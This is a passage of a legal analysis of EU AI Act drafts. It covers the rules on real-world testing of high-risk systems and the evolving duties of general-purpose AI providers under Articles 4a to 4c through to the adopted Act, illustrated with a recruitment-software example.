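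The company first writes a testing plan and sends it to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not object within 30 days, the test can go ahead. The company must also register the test in the EU database and sign an agreement with the chain about who does what. Qualified people must oversee the test, which can last no longer than necessary and never more than 12 months.

Each applicant must then give informed consent under Article 54b. Before agreeing, they must be told what the test is for, how long they will take part, and how to ask the company to reverse or disregard the software's output. They can refuse, or withdraw later without giving a reason, and must not suffer for it. The chain would therefore need a separate process, run by people, for applicants who refuse.

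The software's output must also be reversible. This is easy if a recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking only for comparison. It is much harder if the recruiter reads only the top 40 and fills the jobs from those, because correcting the ranking a month later does not give other applicants the jobs they missed. Companies would have to design their tests to meet this condition.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either reduce the risk at once or stop the test. Article 63a lets the authority suspend, end or order changes to a test. The company is liable for damage to participants.

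### Objections to unsupervised testing

These safeguards depend heavily on the company. The authority approves a document, possibly just by not replying, and may hear nothing more unless someone reports a problem. Outsiders could not easily help check the tests, because the June text keeps their database entries closed to the public unless the company agrees to open them. Consent is also a weaker safeguard when people need something from the organisation asking for it. A job applicant may doubt that they can refuse without consequences, and someone calling an ambulance can hardly read an information sheet and sign a form first.

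France also seems to have weakened the protection of vulnerable people. The March text allowed tests on them only if these were essential for their group and comparable data were not available otherwise. The June text adds a looser duty to protect them appropriately. This apparently replaces the March conditions, though plain-text copies of the June text include both.

The case for allowing real-world tests is that laboratories cannot reproduce everything that happens in a busy recruitment office, so a company that never tries its product there may discover problems only after selling it to hundreds of employers. Estonia agreed that real-world testing was valuable but wanted it done inside sandboxes, under direct supervision. It also warned that lengthy entry procedures could drive companies away from sandboxes or real-world testing altogether. In June, France expressly allowed supervised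 tests inside sandboxes, on terms agreed with the authority, but kept the separate route for testing outside them.

Estonia's approach looks better for uses where people cannot easily refuse or where a mistake is hard to undo. For a limited recruitment trial in which a person still reads every application, the French conditions seem adequate, provided the authority reads the plan.

The general approach kept unsupervised testing, as SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. The general approach also let people complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches of the Act, which would give test subjects someone other than the company to complain to. Parliament's position did not allow testing outside sandboxes. In October 2023, the Council's presidency proposed a compromise based on the general approach, with additional safeguards (Council of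 the EU, 2023).

Article 60 of the adopted Act permits the tests but limits them to six months, extendable once by another six. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must have no negative effect on the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards.

Negotiators returned to the subject in 2026 with an additional Article 60a. A Council draft would have required member states to set detailed rules on governance and liability before certain systems could undergo such tests, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The negotiators had provisionally agreed on a revised version by 17 April 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

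## General-purpose AI: Articles 4a to 4c

The high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, but a company that sells a language model does not name a single use for it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and it can translate, summarise and answer questions. Customers decide later whether to use it to write menus or rank job applicants. Under the Commission's wording, the developer could easily have had no high-risk duties, while a customer that built recruitment software on the model would have had to document training data it had never seen.

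### From Article 52a to the French articles

Under Slovenia's Article 52a, added in November 2021, selling a general-purpose system did not by itself make it subject to the Act. Anyone who then sold or used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a system with such a purpose, became the provider and bore all the obligations under the Act. The same rule applied to open-source software.

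This approach was simple and placed the duties on the company that had chosen the risky use, but that company may be unable to carry them out. Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) explains that some developers offer their models only through an online interface. Customers can send in data and receive an answer, but they cannot examine the model.

France deleted Article 52a on 13 May 2022 and replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c, the first to give the original provider of a general-purpose system duties of its own. The presidency said in its cover note to the Council of the EU's May text that it wanted a better balance between the providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who build on them. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes the new duties as a subset of the existing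 ones.

Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru and others, with more than 50 signatories, later made a broader case against exemptions like the Slovenian one. Their AI Now Institute paper, *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. Brookings preferred the Slovenian approach, at least for open-source models, because the Act would still regulate a model once someone used it for hiring. That is true, but the recruitment company's legal duties do not give it access to the developer's data or test results.

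### What counts as general-purpose

Under Article 3(1b), a general-purpose AI system is one whose provider means it to carry out "generally applicable functions". The article's examples include translating, answering questions, recognising speech or images, finding patterns and generating audio or video. Such a system may be used in many contexts and form part of many other systems. The definition applies however the provider supplies the system, and expressly includes open-source software.

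The definition is broader than the name suggests. A speech-recognition program that only turns sound into text qualifies, because doctors, call centres and courts can all use it. Brookings found the wording vague. The Council kept the definition until December, and the AI Now Institute recommended it in a brief because it was not limited to chatbots and large language models and so would still work when the technology changed. Both assessments seem fair. A broad definition stays useful for longer, but it also covers many modest tools whose makers have never thought of themselves as developers of general-purpose AI.

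### The duties

Under Article 4a(1), general-purpose AI systems have to comply only with Article 4b, the bans in Article 5 and the transparency rules in Article 52. Under Article 4a(2), these duties apply even if the provider supplies a pre-trained model and the customer then trains it further for a particular job (fine-tuning).

Article 4b covers every general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. In the Council of the EU's June text, the provider of such a system has to:

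- meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, and accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15), and most of those on instructions for use (Article 13);
- check its own documentation and design process against these requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark;
- register the system, monitor it after sale, correct any failure to comply, and keep the documentation for ten years;
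- cooperate with companies that want to build high-risk systems on it, and give them the information they need to comply.

Because these requirements normally refer to an intended purpose, Article 4b(6) tells providers to read that term as the system's possible high-risk uses. (Plain-text copies of the June text also print a sentence in Article 3(12) under which general-purpose systems have no intended purpose. France may have crossed it out, and the December text does not contain it.)

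The duty to help other companies, in Article 4b(5), most directly addresses the problem with Article 52a, but this cooperation must preserve trade secrets and confidential business information "as appropriate". A model developer could rely on this wording to withhold details of its training data, which the recruitment company may need for its own documentation.

France left out several duties that providers of ordinary high-risk systems have:

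- designing the system to keep logs (Article 12), and storing them;
- making human oversight possible (Article 14);
- running a quality management system (Article 17);
- reporting serious incidents to the authorities (Article 62).

It makes sense to leave logging and oversight to the recruitment company, which designs the screens that recruiters see. The other omissions are harder to defend. Quality management covers how a company designs, tests and changes its product, and only the developer can do this for the model. The developer would also have to monitor its model after sale, but would not have to report the serious incidents it found.

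France's May text still required the instructions for a general-purpose system to describe human oversight measures, including technical tools that help people interpret the output. The June text dropped this requirement, Article 13(3)(d). The change is consistent with leaving out Article 14, but the recruitment company still has to design oversight for its own product. To find out whether it can see which parts of a CV influenced the model's answer, it has to ask the developer and rely on Article 4b(5).

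### Two ways out

Under Article 4c, a provider can avoid all these duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in the system's instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion must be made in good faith, and is not justified if the provider "has sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that discovers or hears of statistically significant trends of misuse must take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

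Article 55a(3) exempts micro, small and medium-sized firms from Article 4b altogether, whatever their instructions contain. Under the EU definition, a medium-sized firm can have up to 249 staff and a turnover of €50 million. A firm of that size can train or adapt a model that thousands of other companies use, so a provider's size does not reliably indicate how many people its system affects.

### A language model in recruitment software

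If the CV-ranking company builds its product on another firm's language model and sells it to the supermarket chain, it is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the full requirements for that product. The model developer's duties depend on the instructions it gives, what it knows and its size.

If a large developer does not exclude high-risk uses of its model, Article 4b applies, because the model may be used in a recruitment system. The developer has to consider the risks of such uses, document its training data, assess the model and attach a CE mark. It also has to answer reasonable questions from a company that uses the model to rank CVs.

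If the developer's instructions rule out recruitment and every other high-risk use, and the developer has no particular reason to think that customers will ignore them, Article 4b no longer applies. If the CV-ranking company uses the system anyway, it has no right under the Act to the developer's help. If the developer then learns that many customers are doing the same, it has to act, perhaps by closing their accounts.

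The same exclusion fails if the developer's sales staff advise recruitment firms on how to rank applicants, because the developer then has reason to expect the use it has forbidden. All the duties in Article 4b then apply. The developer may have been selling an unassessed model for years before an authority establishes this.

If the developer has 40 employees and the turnover of a small firm, it has no duties under Article 4b, even if it excludes no uses of its system. If the CV-ranking company is also small, it gets no equivalent relief, because Article 55a(3) covers only the duties for general-purpose systems. It would have to meet almost all the high-risk requirements for a product whose main component it cannot fully examine.

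### Where the drafting fails

Under Recital 12aa, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with the companies that build on them, whether or not their systems may be used as high-risk. But only Article 4b(5) makes this a binding duty, and the exception in Article 4c covers the whole of Article 4b. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty that the articles remove. The presidency could have kept the duty by limiting the exception to paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 4b.

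The words "may be misused" are a bigger problem. Almost any capable language model may be misused, and its developer will usually know that, so an authority that took the phrase literally would reject nearly every exclusion. Most exclusions would stand if the authority instead required specific evidence about the developer's own customers, as "sufficient reasons" perhaps implies. A developer could not tell in advance which reading its national authority would adopt, and authorities in two countries might disagree about the same model.

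Article 4c(3) adds to the confusion by requiring a developer that knows of a significant trend of misuse only to prevent further misuse. Such a developer surely has reason to think that its system may be misused, so its exclusion should fail and Article 4b should apply in full. The requirement is consistent with the good-faith test if authorities judge good faith by what the developer knew when it wrote the exclusion, but France did not specify this.

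The French text is also unclear about which uses a provider has to exclude. It refers to "any high-risk uses". A lawyer could argue, presumably against the drafters' intention, that a provider meets this condition by forbidding only one high-risk use, such as border control, and can then sell freely for others, such as recruitment.

### Objections from industry and open-source developers

On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations asked the EU to take general-purpose AI out of the Act. According to BSA (2022), the software trade association that led the campaign, the associations objected that the rules would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, impose almost impossible duties on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow AI adoption in Europe. BusinessEurope also argued, in its statement on the general approach, that broad regulation of these systems contradicted the Act's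 logic.

Tech Monitor reported an example from their joint paper, in which a developer makes a tool that extracts information from documents, from university transcripts to government forms, and customers adapt it to their needs. The developer would have to assess in advance the risks of uses in many sectors. It would also have to keep monitoring the tool, which could conflict with data protection law if customers' documents contained personal data.

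The point about advance assessment is good, because Article 4b(6) requires the developer to consider every possible high-risk use, not just those its customers have in mind. Adam Leon Smith, a UK industry representative in the EU's AI standards group, defended the rules in the same article. He said that a general-purpose component can itself cause the harm the Act is meant to prevent, and that the risk may be greater when customers use it in ways its developers did not foresee. He also thought the burden was small, since the draft contained a "get-out clause" that required only a line or two in the instructions.

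That answer works for a developer willing to give up high-risk customers, but not for one that wants to sell its document reader to university admissions offices. Such a developer would earn money from the high-risk use, though, so it seems reasonable to ask it to do some of the compliance work.

Smith's defence also shows why others could find the exclusion too easy to use. If a sentence in the instructions is enough, large developers can return to the position they had under Article 52a, and the recruitment company again has to comply on its own. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's demand that general-purpose AI should not be exempt. The French text tries to address the problem by requiring developers to act in good faith and to respond to misuse. These provisions would cover a developer that openly markets to recruiters, but perhaps not one that avoids asking what its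 customers are doing.

Brookings argued that open-source developers could not rely on the same exception, because they cannot monitor or prevent misuse once people have downloaded a model, and so would face legal liability. It feared that fewer groups would publish models such as Bloom, which more than 900 researchers developed together and which supports 46 human languages. Large technology companies would then have more control over the field, and outside researchers would have fewer models to study.

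Brookings somewhat overstated the condition, since Article 4c requires a developer to act on misuse it knows about, not to guarantee that none occurs. It also did not discuss the exemption for small and medium-sized firms, which would cover many open-source developers, though a loose group of volunteers may not count as a firm. The underlying objection is still sound, because the French text demanded "all necessary measures", and a developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers.

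### The Czech redraft

The Czech presidency kept the three articles but postponed the hardest decision, which was how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. In its third compromise text, which the Council of the EU published on 23 September 2022, four days before the industry statement, the requirements no longer applied directly. Instead, the Commission would have to specify how they applied in an *implementing act*, a set of detailed rules made under an existing law. The act would follow a detailed impact assessment and consultation with a committee of national officials.

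The same text replaced "any" high-risk uses with "all" and removed the reference to statistically significant trends. It also tightened Article 55a(3), so that large companies could not avoid the duties by working through small partner or linked firms. However, it left breaches by general-purpose providers off its new list of infringements subject to fines. The Czech presidency corrected this omission in October, in the Council of the EU's fourth compromise text.

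The articles in the Council of the EU's general approach, document 14954/22, compare with the French text as follows:

| Provision | French text, June 2022 | General approach, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 4a(1) | Only Article 4b applies, besides Articles 5 and 52 | Adds Articles 53 and 69, so providers can join sandboxes and codes of conduct |
| 4a(2) | Covers pre-trained models, with or without fine-tuning by the user | Same |
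| 4b(1) | Articles 9, 10, 11, 15 and part of 13 apply directly | All of Articles 8–15 apply, as adapted by an implementing act due within 18 months of the Act's entry into force |
| 4b(2) | Self-assessment, registration, CE mark, monitoring and other provider duties | Same duties, but only once the implementing act applies |
| 4b(3) | Provider assesses its own system | Same |
| 4b(4) | Documentation kept for ten years | Same |
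| 4b(5) | Provider helps companies that build high-risk systems | Adds confidentiality rules; the Commission may specify what information to share |
| 4b(6) | "Intended purpose" means possible high-risk uses | Same |
| 4c(1) | Provider excludes "any" high-risk uses | Provider excludes "all" high-risk uses |
| 4c(2) | Good faith; no exclusion if there is sufficient reason to expect misuse | Same |
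| 4c(3) | All necessary measures against statistically significant trends of misuse | Necessary and proportionate measures against any known misuse, depending on its scale and seriousness |

The new wording of Article 4c(1) closed the loophole for developers that excluded only one use, and proportionality gave open-source developers a better defence. But Article 4c still removed the duty to cooperate, and the phrase "may be misused" remained.

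The effect of the new Article 4b(1) is harder to judge. It refers to all the high-risk requirements, including the logging and human oversight that France had left out, so the Commission could have imposed heavier duties than France's text did. It could also have adapted the requirements so much that little of them remained. If the Commission had missed its deadline, the main duties would not have started at all.

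The Council defended this solution by arguing that the member states would be properly involved and have the final say on how the requirements applied. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that such a central question belonged in the legislation itself, not with the EU's administration. It opposed including general-purpose AI in any case, and wanted guaranteed cooperation along the supply chain instead. Its criticism of the procedure is persuasive, because Parliament has no vote on an implementing act and governments were agreeing to regulate these systems without deciding what the rules would require. However, the French list of articles had circulated for only a few months, and nobody had tested it on a real model.

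### The adopted Act

In its 2023 position, Parliament instead set duties for *foundation models*, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and wrote these duties into the law itself. France's presidency had first proposed duties for providers of general-purpose AI, but France now resisted binding rules for foundation models. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in calling for developers of these models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions.

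Later that month, the Spanish presidency combined elements of both positions in a Council of the EU note. It proposed limited duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose most advanced capabilities could seriously harm society as a whole. Developers could use codes of practice to show that they complied.

The adopted Act follows this design. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. It must also prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is open source and has no systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk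 if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Spanish note.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A month earlier, 46 chief executives had added to the pressure for a delay (Caroli and Uuk, 2025, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*). Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to publish their training summaries (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*).

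The language-model developer in the example can no longer avoid these duties by forbidding use in recruitment in its instructions, or by being small. Article 25 of the adopted Act keeps a small part of Article 4c, for companies that turn someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider normally has to help them comply, unless it has clearly stated that they must not make the system high-risk.
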